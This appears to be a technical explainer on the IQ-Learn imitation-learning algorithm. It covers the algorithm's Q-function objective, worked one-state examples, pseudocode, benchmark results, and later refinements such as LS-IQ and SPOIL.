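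$$r_1=1-\frac{p}{0.8}, \qquad r_2=1-\frac{1-p}{0.2}.$$

The softmax policy requires the difference between the rewards to equal the log-odds of the first action, because both actions have the same successor:

$$5-6.25p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The solution is $p\approx0.68$. For $c=0.05$, the left side is ten times as large and the solution is $p\approx0.78$. The full solutions are below.

| | $c=0.5$ | $c=0.05$ |
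|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first action | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Rewards $r_1, r_2$ | $0.15,\ -0.60$ | $0.25,\ -1.01$ |
| Value of the state | 5.37 | 5.02 |
| $Q(a_1), Q(a_2)$ | $4.98,\ 4.23$ | $4.77,\ 3.50$ |

We can check the first column against the game over occupancy measures, whose objective is $\chi^2/(4c)$ minus the entropy. At $p=0.68$ this objective equals $-0.58$, the same as $J^*$.

The Q-values are much larger than the rewards because they include the discounted sum of future entropy bonuses. At $c=0.5$, the learner's average reward is about $-0.09$ per step, while the entropy bonus is about 0.63. Their sum, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)=10$, gives the state's value of 5.37. Only the difference between the two Q-values affects the policy.

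Unlike ValueDICE's $q$, the solved $Q$ determines the policy, which is a softmax of $Q$ over actions. With two actions whose Q-values differ by 0.75, the policy chooses the higher-valued one 68% of the time.

### What the Q-function replaces

IQ-Learn removes the separate reward network from the two-player procedure, because $Q$ and the transition rule determine the reward. When the set of actions is finite, it also removes the search for a policy after each change of reward, because the softmax formula gives the best response directly.

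$J^*(Q)$ is the minimum over all policies for the reward $r_Q$, so maximising $J^*$ still solves the max-min problem that inverse reinforcement learning started with. The learner in the example takes the first action 68% of the time whether we solve the game with two players or with one. Garg and colleagues describe the method as non-adversarial, which is accurate for training when the softmax is available exactly, because the policy no longer has to be updated by gradient steps as the reward changes.

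Moulin and colleagues point out that IQ-Learn optimises the dual function of a saddle-point problem, meaning the function left after minimising over policies. They object that this function can be difficult to optimise. Without entropy and a penalty, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[Q(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q(s,a')\Big],$$

which has a kink wherever two actions tie for the highest Q-value. An expert that mixes its actions makes such ties unavoidable at the maximum. The entropy bonus smooths the kinks by replacing the maximum with a log-sum-exp. Moulin and colleagues instead keep the policy as a separate player. In each round, they choose the $Q$ that makes the expert look best relative to the current policy, then multiply the policy's action probabilities by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale them to sum to one.

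In continuous action spaces, IQ-Learn also needs a separate policy network to approximate the softmax. *RAPID* (2025), for example, uses a variant of IQ-Learn to train drones to navigate at high speed from camera images. It attributes faster learning to the absence of a reward network, but it still trains a policy network alongside the Q-function. The policy network has a known target in each state, the softmax of the current Q-values, but this target changes whenever $Q$ does.

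## IQ-Learn as an algorithm and how well it imitates

IQ-Learn needs little new code. Garg and colleagues implement it in about 15 lines on top of two standard algorithms, deep Q-learning for finite sets of actions and soft actor-critic (SAC) for continuous ones. SAC trains a Q-network and a policy network together, with an entropy bonus. The new lines replace the usual loss for the Q-network with the objective derived above,

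$$J^*(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s')\big)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s_0)],$$

and estimate its averages from samples.

### One step on the Q-function

With finitely many actions, the algorithm draws expert transitions $(s,a,s')$ and computes the implied reward $r=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ for each. The derivative of a log-sum-exp is an average under the softmax policy, so one expert transition and one starting state contribute the gradient

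$$\phi'(r)\Big[\nabla Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_Q(a'\mid s')\nabla Q(s',a')\Big]-(1-\gamma)\sum_{a_0}\pi_Q(a_0\mid s_0)\nabla Q(s_0,a_0).$$

Where $\phi$ is increasing, a step along this gradient raises the Q-value of the expert's action. It lowers the Q-values in the next state and the starting state, most of all for the actions the current policy takes most often.

In the one-state task with $\gamma=0.9$ and $c=0.5$, both Q-values start at zero. The gradient is 0.52 for the first action and $-0.46$ for the second, so a step of size 0.5 raises the first action's probability from 50% to 62%. After ten steps, the probability is about 71%. It then drifts down to its solution value of 68% over roughly a thousand further steps, while the Q-values climb to 4.98 and 4.23. The gap between the Q-values settles quickly, but their overall level settles slowly because adding a constant to both changes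 each implied reward by only $1-\gamma$ times that constant.

### Estimating the starting term

The second term of $J^*$ involves only starting states. When Garg and colleagues estimated it directly, the network overfitted the values of those states. They use the telescoping identity to replace it with an average over transitions,

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s_0)]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big],$$

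which holds for any occupancy measure $\mu$. Online, half the samples come from a replay buffer of the learner's own experience and half from the expert. Offline, all of them come from the expert.

The identity requires samples weighted by $\gamma^t$, whereas replay buffers usually draw all steps with equal probability. Over an episode of $T$ steps, equal weights give

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V(s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})\big]=\frac{V(s_0)-\gamma V(s_T)}{T}+\frac{1-\gamma}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}V(s_t).$$

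For long episodes, this is close to $1-\gamma$ times the average value of all visited states. The practical estimator therefore penalizes high values along the whole path, not only at its start. That fits the improved stability Garg and colleagues observed, but it is a slightly different objective.

### The policy step for continuous actions

With continuous actions, a policy network $\pi$ approximates the softmax. The Q step maximises $J(\pi,Q)$ with the policy fixed. The policy step then maximises

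$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

over a batch of states $\mathcal{B}$. This is the ordinary SAC step. It raises $V^\pi$ in every sampled state, which reduces the KL divergence from $\pi$ to the softmax policy.

Updating the policy by gradient descent on $J$ can move it away from the softmax where $\phi$ is decreasing, as the earlier 99% example showed. This happens because the policy affects the expert term of $J$ only through $V^\pi(s')$, and the derivative of that term with respect to $V^\pi(s')$ is $-\gamma\phi'(r)$, which changes sign when the implied reward $r$ passes the peak of $\phi$. The SAC step does not reverse direction in this way. It also trains the policy in states from the replay buffer, while the gradient of $J$ trains it only in starting states and the states that follow expert states.

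Garg and colleagues argue that enough SAC steps lead to the solution, whereas adversarial policy steps have no such guarantee. They assume $Q$ and the policy are unrestricted functions, so their argument doesn't cover two neural networks that change together.

For continuous control, IQ-Learn also changes the penalty. The derivation penalises $r^2$ only on expert samples, but the implementation averages $c\,r^2$ over expert and learner samples together. This makes the Q-values more stable, but the penalty no longer corresponds to the chi-squared distance between $\rho$ and $\rho_E$.

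In pseudocode, with $V(s)$ computed as a log-sum-exp for finite actions and as $Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ for an action drawn from $\pi$ otherwise:

```
initialise Q (and a policy pi, if actions are continuous)
repeat:
    online: act in the environment, add (s, a, s') to the buffer
    E = expert batch;  B = buffer batch (offline: empty)
    r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - gamma * V(s')
    expert    = mean of r over E
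    start     = mean of V(s) - gamma * V(s') over E and B
    penalty   = c * mean of r^2 over E  (continuous control: over E and B)
    take a gradient step on Q to increase expert - start - penalty
    continuous: take a gradient step on pi to increase Q(s,a) - log pi(a|s)
```

### Settings that mattered

The underlying algorithms' default settings mostly worked, except for the entropy weight, which Garg and colleagues set to 0.01 for robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and 0.0001 for Atari games. Dividing the objective by an entropy weight $\beta$, and measuring rewards in units of $\beta$, gives an objective with entropy weight 1 and penalty coefficient $\beta c$. A weight of 0.01 therefore has the same effect on the optimal policy as making $c$ a hundred times smaller. In the one-state task with $c=0.5$, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.01 moves the solution from 68% to 79.8%, almost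 the expert's 80%.

But without the entropy bonus and the penalty, the objective has the kinks described earlier. Moulin and colleagues argue that this is why IQ-Learn relies heavily on both.

Computing $V(s')$ with a target network, a slowly updated copy of the Q-network, helped on the MuJoCo robots. Because the copy stays fixed during each step, no gradient passes through $V(s')$, so the update is no longer an exact gradient step on the objective. On Atari the target network made a noticeable difference only in Space Invaders, and in the offline tests it just slowed training. The harder robot tasks also needed a policy learning rate ten times lower than the Q-network's.

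The chi-squared and Wasserstein-1 penalties both worked better than total variation. Wasserstein-1 was harder to stabilise on complex tasks, so all the published online results use chi-squared. Jensen-Shannon did about as well as chi-squared in the lunar-landing comparison described earlier, but Garg and colleagues preferred chi-squared, partly because it is easier to interpret.

### Variants of the objective

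Some extensions change what enters the Q-objective. For demonstrations that record states but not actions, Garg and colleagues replace the expert's action in the first term with one from the current policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E,\,a\sim\pi_Q}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s')\big)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s_0)].$$

They block the gradient through the choice of action, so updates to $Q$ cannot raise the objective just by changing which actions the policy samples. On Hopper, this variant scored 2,507 with one demonstration and 3,465 with ten, against the expert's 3,533.

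With several cooperating agents, a single Q-function over joint actions becomes impractical because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Training a separate IQ-Learn for each agent avoids this, but each agent then faces an environment that changes as the others learn. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2024), in *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, give each agent its own Q-function, soft value and implied reward. One mixing network combines the rewards into a joint reward, and another combines the values into a joint value. These replace $r$ and $V$ in the objective. The loss, which is the negative of the objective, stays convex in the agents' Q-values if both mixing networks are convex and non-decreasing.

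### The 2021 benchmarks

Garg and colleagues tested the online version on five MuJoCo robots. For each robot, they trained an expert with SAC and gave the imitators one complete demonstration. The scores are averages over several seeds.

| Task | GAIL | Discriminator-Actor-Critic | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
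| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

On Humanoid, IQ-Learn reached 98% of the expert's score while every other method failed. Increasing the number of demonstrations to ten did not close the gap. IQ-Learn then scored 5,288, behavioural cloning 2,057, ValueDICE 2,001 and GAIL 372. Ho and Ermon showed in 2016 that GAIL can learn to control a simulated humanoid, but they used at least 80 demonstrations and 75 million environment steps. The 2021 comparison is therefore evidence that IQ-Learn needs less data, but it provides little evidence about what GAIL can achieve with more.

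IQ-Learn also held its performance better than ValueDICE did. With one HalfCheetah demonstration, ValueDICE began to overfit after about 100,000 updates, while IQ-Learn stayed near the expert's score.

The Atari tests used screen images as input and 20 demonstrations per game. IQ-Learn came close to the expert on Pong (19 against 21), Space Invaders (807 against 823) and Seaquest (2,349 against 2,393), and beat the expert on Q*bert (12,940 against 11,496). It did less well on Breakout (320 against 376) and BeamRider (3,025 against 4,295). It converged in about 300,000 environment steps, while ordinary Q-learning on the true reward takes more than a million. GAIL and ValueDICE played almost at random even after a million steps. The closest competitor was SQIL, a simpler method that runs soft Q-learning with a reward of 1 on expert transitions and 0 on the learner's. On a scale from random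 play to the expert, IQ-Learn's scores were three to seven times higher than SQIL's.

The offline tests used three small control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft. Garg and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 15 and kept only every 20th step of each, or every fifth for the landing task. Over ten seeds, IQ-Learn outperformed behavioral cloning, ValueDICE and two other offline methods. With one demonstration subsampled this way, it matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole.

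### What the robot tests cannot show

In these MuJoCo tasks, transitions are deterministic and every episode starts from almost the same pose. One recorded run therefore shows nearly everything the robot needs to do, and a policy that learned to follow it would score like the expert. A single sampled next state also gives the exact value of $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, so these tests cannot reveal errors in estimating it. When transitions are random, squaring the sampled reward adds $c\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V(s')$ to the penalty.

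Garg and colleagues ran some smaller tests without these simplifications. In the first, an action leads with equal probability to either of two states, and the only demonstration never visits one of them. The correct action in that unvisited state leads back to the expert's path. Over 100 steps, cloning earned 54 on average, while online IQ-Learn and SQIL both earned the full 100. So online IQ-Learn can recover from a random transition that the expert data does not cover. The task has only three states, though, so it gives little evidence about randomness in large problems.

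In another test, the lunar lander started at the top left of the screen, while the demonstrations still began at the top centre. With offline IQ-Learn, the lander usually flew off the screen. With the online version, it learned to move to the centre and land from there, and scored about 250 with ten demonstrations. It helped to penalise rewards on the learner's states as well as the expert's.

The most informative test uses a two-jointed arm whose target moves at random in every episode. The expert scores about 990.

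| Demonstrations | Offline IQ-Learn | Online IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 271 |
| 5 | 120 | 485 |
| 10 | 211 | 545 |
| 20 | 325 | 735 |
| 50 | not tested | 926 |

With 50 demonstrations, GAIL scored 440 and cloning 325, so IQ-Learn kept a large advantage. But IQ-Learn needed 50 demonstrations to approach the expert on an easy arm task, even though it needed only one on Humanoid. The one-demonstration results depend heavily on the episodes being similar.

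### Later comparisons

Independent assessments from 2025 and 2026 are mostly less favourable. Chirra and colleagues describe IQ-Learn's record in later benchmarks as mixed. They also consider it less flexible than adversarial methods when demonstrations lack actions or when designers want to add their own terms to the reward.

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports that IQ-Learn performed poorly on Atari games when given a tenth of a single-life demonstration. Garg and colleagues had used 20 complete demonstrations.

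Instability also returns in the continuous version, where the Q step pushes down soft values that the policy step pushes up. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this adversarial training and compares its stability problems to GAIL's. Its evidence comes from IQ-MPC, which uses IQ-Learn's objective to train the critic of an agent with a learned model of its environment. On some tasks IQ-MPC could not stay at the expert's level during long training, and on others an overly strong critic hindered the policy's learning.

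Newer cloning methods do much better than IQ-Learn on robot manipulation. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares success rates on five tasks from each of two simulated benchmarks. IQ-Learn averaged 69.8% on RoboMimic and 68.9% on Meta-World. Diffusion Policy, which clones the expert by learning to turn random noise into actions, averaged 91.2% and 90.7%. On RoboMimic, the gap was under five percentage points for lifting an object (95.2% against 100%) and 33 points for hanging a tool (44.2% against 77.2%). IQ-Learn still had the highest average of the three inverse reinforcement learning methods on both benchmarks. Part of Diffusion Policy's lead may come from its more expressive policy, which can represent several distinct ways of performing the same movement, rather than from a better imitation objective.

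IQ-Learn can also be slow to train, even though it learns only one function. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, timed several methods with the same budget of environment steps. On a small maze, IQ-Learn took 6.9 hours and AIRL took 1.4. The times were 13.7 and 9.6 hours on a simulated kitchen, and 14.9 and 4.8 hours on a task with a robot hand and a pen. Two adversarial methods with diffusion-based discriminators were also faster than IQ-Learn on every task. The 2021 claim that IQ-Learn is efficient was about the number of environment steps, which matters most when steps are hard to collect, as on a physical robot.

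Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) used IQ-Learn in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* to learn how experts arrange large components on a chip. They took 50 expert-assisted layouts of one design from each of two benchmarks, and converted each layout into a demonstration that places one component at a time. They trained a separate policy on the reward implied by $Q$, and on the designs used for training, the policy's layouts were comparable to the experts'. A reward trained on preferences between expert and random placements identified the expert's move more accurately on those designs, but IQ-Learn's reward did much better on an unseen design that differed greatly from them. The task suits IQ-Learn's derivation unusually well. The actions are cells on a grid, so the softmax is exact, and each placement has only one possible result, so a single successor state gives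 the exact implied reward.

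## When the substitution is exact and when it breaks

The equality $\max_Q J^*(Q)=\max_r\min_\pi L(\pi,r)$ assumes a table with one free Q-value per state-action pair, exact averages over the data and the dynamics, and a reward penalty that involves only the expert. Implementations rarely meet all these conditions. For continuous control, Garg and colleagues penalise rewards on learner samples as well. They also sample a single next state and give the end of an episode a value of zero. Each departure changes the optimisation problem for Q, and small examples show by how much.

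### Rewards past the peak of phi

As noted earlier, $J^*$ can stop being concave in $Q$ once rewards pass the peak of the chi-squared function $\phi(x)=x-cx^2$, at $x=1/(2c)$.

In the one-state task with the 80/20 expert, $\gamma=0.9$ and $c=0.5$, the peak is at a reward of 1. At $Q=(40,40)$, both implied rewards are about 3.4 and $J^*=-6.39$. The average of $J^*$ at $Q=(41,39)$ and $Q=(39,41)$ is $-6.08$. $J^*$ is therefore not concave in $Q$, because its value at the midpoint is lower than the average of its values at the two ends.

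A full table of Q-values nevertheless has no false maxima. With $G(r)=\min_\pi L(\pi,r)$, the earlier argument comes down to the chain rule,

$$\nabla_Q J^*=(I-\gamma P_{\pi_Q})^{\top}\,\nabla_r G,$$

in which the matrix is invertible and $G$ is concave in the reward.

The argument requires that every Q-value can vary freely. Suppose a model can change the gap between the two Q-values but their average is fixed at 40. $J^*$ is then highest when the second action's Q-value is about 2.9 above the first's, and the learner takes the expert's preferred action only 5% of the time. With a full table of Q-values, optimization would move away from this point, because lowering both Q-values together still increases $J^*$. A permanently fixed average is an extreme case, but in the gradient steps described earlier, the average settled far more slowly than the gap.

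One way to avoid the problem is to use a $\phi$ that rises throughout, such as the one for Jensen-Shannon or reverse KL. Another is to flatten the chi-squared $\phi$ at its peak, so that it stays at $1/(4c)$ for every reward above $1/(2c)$. Flattening it leaves the distance unchanged, because the best reward against any learner, $(1-\rho/\rho_E)/(2c)$, never exceeds $1/(2c)$. The flattened function is concave and never decreases, so $J^*$ is concave everywhere.

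### Penalising the learner's rewards

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, analyse the penalty that IQ-Learn uses in practice for continuous control. With expert and learner samples in equal numbers, it is

$$\psi=\frac c2\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r^2]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r^2]\Big).$$

The policy now affects the penalty through $\rho$. For a fixed reward, the policy player maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Big[r+\frac c2\,r^2\Big]+H(\pi).$$

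The best response is therefore the softmax of the Q-function for $r+\frac c2r^2$, while IQ-Learn still uses the softmax of the Q-function for $r$. For example, suppose $c=0.5$ and the two actions in the one-state task have rewards of 0 and $-2$. IQ-Learn's softmax takes the first action 88% of the time. The squared term turns $-2$ into $-1$, so the true best response takes the first action only 73% of the time. The policy player benefits from visiting state-action pairs with large rewards of either sign, because the reward player's penalty is larger there.

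The two players can still swap places, because the new term is linear in $\rho$ and the objective remains concave in $r$. For each pair, the reward player maximises $(\rho_E-\rho)\,r-\frac c2(\rho_E+\rho)\,r^2$, which gives

$$r=\frac1c\cdot\frac{\rho_E-\rho}{\rho_E+\rho},\qquad
\psi^*=\frac1{2c}\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\rho_E-\rho)^2}{\rho_E+\rho}=\frac1c\,\chi^2\Big(\rho_E,\frac{\rho_E+\rho}2\Big).$$

Here $\psi^*$ is the resulting distance between the expert and an equal mixture of expert and learner. The best rewards lie between $-1/c$ and $1/c$, and the distance never exceeds $1/c$.

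Al-Hafez and colleagues then complete the squares. For a fixed policy, the part of the objective that depends on the reward equals a constant minus

$$\frac c2\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[(r-\tfrac1c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[(r+\tfrac1c)^2\big]\Big).$$

Substituting $r=Q-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ turns each term into a squared Bellman error, the squared gap between $Q(s,a)$ and a fixed reward plus the discounted next value. The Q step is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of $1/c$ on expert samples and $-1/c$ on learner samples. With a coefficient of $c=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the rewards are 2 and $-2$, and their discounted sums lie between $-200$ and 200.

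*SQIL* (2019) had already proposed a very similar algorithm that uses rewards of 1 and 0, but did not derive it from this game. The paper interprets the algorithm as behavioural cloning with a regulariser that encourages long-horizon imitation. Al-Hafez and colleagues point out that their own derivation cannot produce those rewards, because the learner's target is always negative.

The difference is smaller than it looks. With equal batches, SQIL's squared errors are smallest when

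$$r=\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E+\rho}=\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac{\rho_E-\rho}{\rho_E+\rho}.$$

This is the mixture reward for $c=2$ plus a constant of one half, and it also equals the output of GAIL's best discriminator. The constant affects the policy only in tasks that end, where it favours long episodes. Garg and colleagues object that the same pair can earn 1 or 0 depending on which batch it came from, so SQIL's updates have no unique point to converge to. However, each pair's average label is well defined, so the objection is more about noise near the solution than about the solution itself.

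Al-Hafez and colleagues correct the policy step by training an extra critic that estimates the discounted sum of squared implied rewards. They add $c/2$ times this estimate to the Q-function before taking the softmax. In the one-state task with the 80/20 expert and $c=0.5$, the corrected solution takes the first action 65.9% of the time and the uncorrected one 66.5%. The two are close because the rewards are small when the learner roughly matches the expert.

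The gap is wider if the expert never takes the second action. The corrected learner then takes it 22% of the time, and the uncorrected learner takes it 11% of the time. But with an entropy weight of 0.01, as in IQ-Learn's robot experiments, both probabilities are practically zero. That may be why the extra critic had little effect in the experiments of Al-Hafez and colleagues.

### Where the expert rarely goes

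When the penalty applies only to expert samples, $J^*$ may have no maximum if the expert never visits some state-action pair that the softmax policy can reach. Suppose the expert always takes the first action in the one-state task. As long as the first action's reward is below the peak of $\phi$, lowering the second Q-value always increases $J^*$. That Q-value therefore keeps falling, in ever smaller steps, and the learner approaches the expert's policy without reaching it.

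Rare visits cause trouble too. Let $c=0.5$, $\rho_E=0.01$ and $\rho=0.5$ for some pair. The best reward is

$$\frac1{2c}\Big(1-\frac{\rho}{\rho_E}\Big)=1-50=-49$$

under the original penalty, and

$$\frac1c\cdot\frac{\rho_E-\rho}{\rho_E+\rho}=2\cdot\frac{-0.49}{0.51}\approx-1.92$$

under the mixture penalty. In a set of 100 expert pairs, an occupancy of 0.01 means one visit. A second visit would move the first reward from $-49$ to $-24$, and the second only from $-1.92$ to $-1.85$. The original reward thus depends heavily on small accidents of sampling, and the Q-function passes these errors back to earlier states. Al-Hafez and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in stability to the mixture's bounds.

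A small mixture distance still guarantees good imitation. If the distance is $D$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_{s,a}|\rho_E-\rho|\le 2\sqrt{cD}.$$

For any true reward between $-1$ and 1, the learner's return is therefore at most $2\sqrt{cD}/(1-\gamma)$ below the expert's.

The disadvantage is that every pair visited only by the learner gets the same reward, $-1/c$, no matter how far it is from the expert's path. Bounded rewards also limit how strongly the learner can avoid an action, which is why the corrected learner above still took the unseen action 22% of the time. Lowering $c$ or the entropy weight reduces how often this happens, but lowering $c$ also raises the bound on the rewards.

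### One next state instead of an average

The implied reward contains the expected value of the next state, but a recorded transition contains only one next state. For terms that are linear in the reward this is harmless, because sampling errors average out, but squaring adds the variance term mentioned earlier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big]=r_Q(s,a)^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[V(s')\big].$$

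If $V(s')$ is 0 or 10 with equal probability, its variance is 25, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the chi-squared penalty grows by $20.25c$. A reward of 4.5 would produce a penalty equal to that increase.

Kang stresses that this extra term depends on $Q$ and does not shrink with more data. It favours Q-functions that give similar values to all possible outcomes of an action, even when some are much worse than others. In the example with $c=0.5$, the extra term pulls the two next-state values together 4.5 times as strongly as the linear reward term pushes each of them down.

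Any strictly concave $\phi$ has a similar bias, because the average of $\phi$ over sampled rewards is lower than $\phi$ of the average reward. The bias can be far larger for reverse KL, where $\phi(x)=-e^{-x}$. The expert term then contains $e^{\gamma\mathbb{E}[V(s')]}=e^{4.5}\approx90$, which sampling replaces with the average of $1$ and $e^9$, about 4,052. Total variation and Wasserstein-1 use a linear $\phi$, so single samples do not bias the expert term.

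In deterministic environments, $V(s')$ has no variance and the problem disappears. In a simulator that can return to the same state and repeat the action, one can draw two independent next states and multiply the two rewards, which gives $r_Q^2$ on average. Recorded data rarely contain two independent outcomes of the same state-action pair.

Kang describes a correction for recorded data. A second function $\zeta(s,a)$ learns to predict $V(s')$ by regression, and the algorithm subtracts the remaining squared error:

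$$\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2-\gamma^2\big(V(s')-\zeta(s,a)\big)^2.$$

If $\zeta$ is exact, this expression averages to $r_Q^2$. Kang uses the correction in a different estimator, at actions whose reward is known in advance, but the identity also holds for IQ-Learn's penalty. The correction's accuracy depends on the regression, which may have few examples of each pair.

A target network also removes this bias from each gradient step, because it holds $V(s')$ fixed while $Q(s,a)$ changes. For a related value-estimation method, Kang shows that target networks make the updates steadier without changing the solution they converge to. If the updates converge, they reach a fixed point within the chosen function class. This point may differ from the true value function if the class does not contain that function.

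### Limits on Q and limits on the reward

Some penalties work by restricting the reward, and it is tempting to put the same restriction on the Q-network. For total variation, Garg and colleagues start from rewards of size at most $\frac12$ and derive the bound

$$|Q|\le\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac12+\log|A|\Big),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. They enforce it by passing the network's output through a tanh function. Every allowed reward produces a Q-function within the bound, but the converse is false. With two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 11.9. If $Q(s,a)$ is at the upper limit and both Q-values in the next state are at the lower limit, the implied reward is

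$$11.9-0.9\times(-11.9+0.69)\approx22.0,$$

which is 44 times the allowed size. The algorithm then no longer minimises total variation, and this may have contributed to its weaker results in their experiments.

A smooth Q-function can also imply a reward that is not smooth. Suppose two almost identical states lie on either side of a cliff edge, and stepping forward from one leads to a state with value 10, while stepping forward from the other leads to a state with value 0. A smooth Q-function can give the two steps the same value, but with $\gamma=0.9$ their implied rewards differ by $0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

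When the dynamics are deterministic and smooth, a bound on the slope of $Q$ also bounds the slope of the implied reward. If $Q$ has slope at most $K$, and moving the current state and action by one unit moves the next state by at most $M$ units, the implied reward has slope at most $K(1+\gamma M)$. Dividing the bound on $Q$ by $1+\gamma M$ keeps the implied reward's slope within $K$, but also excludes some allowed rewards. A more direct approach is to compute the implied reward on each sampled transition and penalise any violation of the limit, although this cannot enforce the limit on transitions outside the data.

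Moulin and colleagues instead require their class of Q-functions to contain the Q-function of every policy under the true reward. This makes their upper bound on the learner's loss, described earlier, valid for every learner. Without this condition, the bound can fail. For example, if the class contains only functions that give all actions the same value, the bound is zero for every learner, however bad.

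Under this condition their algorithm, SPOIL, can come within $\epsilon$ of any expert's normalised return, even an expert that no simple policy class could represent. If the Q-functions are linear in $d$ known features, the number of expert samples required is of order

$$\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For general function classes, the dependence worsens to $1/\epsilon^4$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ is already 100 million. The guarantee therefore says more about how the error shrinks than about how much data a real task needs.

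### Absorbing states and time limits

IQ-Learn sets the value of an absorbing state to zero. In the original game, this forces the reward player to give that state zero reward. Any difference in how much time the expert and the learner spend there then doesn't affect the solution.

This can favor failure early in training. With $c=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a walking robot that stays upright but moves nothing like the expert receives $-2$ per step, for a discounted return of $-200$. If it falls, it receives $-2$ once and nothing afterwards, so falling gives a higher return.

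Al-Hafez and colleagues replace the zero with

$$V(s_A)=\frac{r_A}{1-\gamma},$$

where $s_A$ is the absorbing state and $r_A$ is $1/c$ on expert samples and $-1/c$ on learner samples. A fall that only the learner experiences now has a long-run value of $-200$. If the expert and the learner reach an ending equally often, the two targets average to zero.

The first test of the change was a toy task in which a point mass has to reach a central area and the episode ends if it enters a forbidden one. The agent did not reach the goal consistently with IQ-Learn's rule, but it solved the task with the new rule.

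They then trained three versions of LS-IQ on Humanoid with the same $c$, so the theoretical limits on the Q-values were again $-200$ and 200:

- With the new rule, and with the target Q-values clipped to these limits, the agent learned the task. The Q-values of transitions into a fall moved towards $-200$.
- With clipping but a value of zero for absorbing states, some training runs failed. Falls had average Q-values between $-2$ and $-6$, and in the failed runs ordinary transitions scored about the same or worse.
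- With neither change, the Q-values exploded and performance varied widely between runs, although some runs still did reasonably well.

When an episode stops only because of a time limit, the algorithm should keep the learned $V(s')$ for the last recorded state, because the task would have continued. If that value is 50 and $\gamma=0.99$, treating the state as absorbing with value zero raises the implied reward of the final transition by 49.5.

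The cut-off also affects the telescoping identity used to estimate the starting value. Over $T$ recorded steps,

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[V(s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})\big]=(1-\gamma)\big[V(s_0)-\gamma^TV(s_T)\big].$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $\gamma^T$ is 0.37 after 100 steps and about 0.00004 after 1,000, so the error is negligible for long recordings but not for short ones.

Al-Hafez and colleagues identify another problem with recordings of repetitive movements such as walking, which usually stop at a fixed length rather than at a terminal state. Without terminal states, the Bellman errors on expert samples do little to determine the overall level of the Q-values. The researchers therefore train the Q-value of every expert pair directly towards the highest possible value, $1/(c(1-\gamma))$, or 200 in the example above. This also removes the next-state sampling bias from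 the expert term, which no longer contains a next state.

Fixing the target changes the original min-max problem. When the learner matches the expert, the implied reward should be zero everywhere, but the target for expert pairs remains 200. Al-Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective is not equivalent to the old one and justify it only intuitively. They leave the size of the resulting bias for future work.

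### How the repaired algorithms performed

Al-Hafez and colleagues compared LS-IQ with GAIL, a GAIL variant called VAIL, SQIL and two versions of IQ-Learn. They tested the methods on five standard MuJoCo robots and a simulated Atlas humanoid, and implemented them all in the same software. LS-IQ matched or outperformed the other methods in the main tests, which used 1, 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations.

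The fixed target for expert pairs improved performance considerably and was among the most useful changes, although it had the weakest theoretical support. Limiting the entropy bonus on expert states also helped, especially on Humanoid. The comparison may favour LS-IQ somewhat, because its $c$ and entropy weight were tuned for each environment, while the baselines kept their published settings on the standard robots.

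IQ-Learn without the telescoping estimate did poorly on Atlas, Walker and Hopper, where falls can end an episode early. Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect the cause is the zero value for absorbing states. The telescoping version should be less affected, because it treats every state the learner visits as a starting state and so lowers the values of states that lead to a fall.

LS-IQ also did well without expert actions. A separate network, trained on the learner's own experience, inferred the expert's missing actions from pairs of successive states. Returns stayed close to those with recorded actions, while IQ-Learn without telescoping did not converge in any of these tests.

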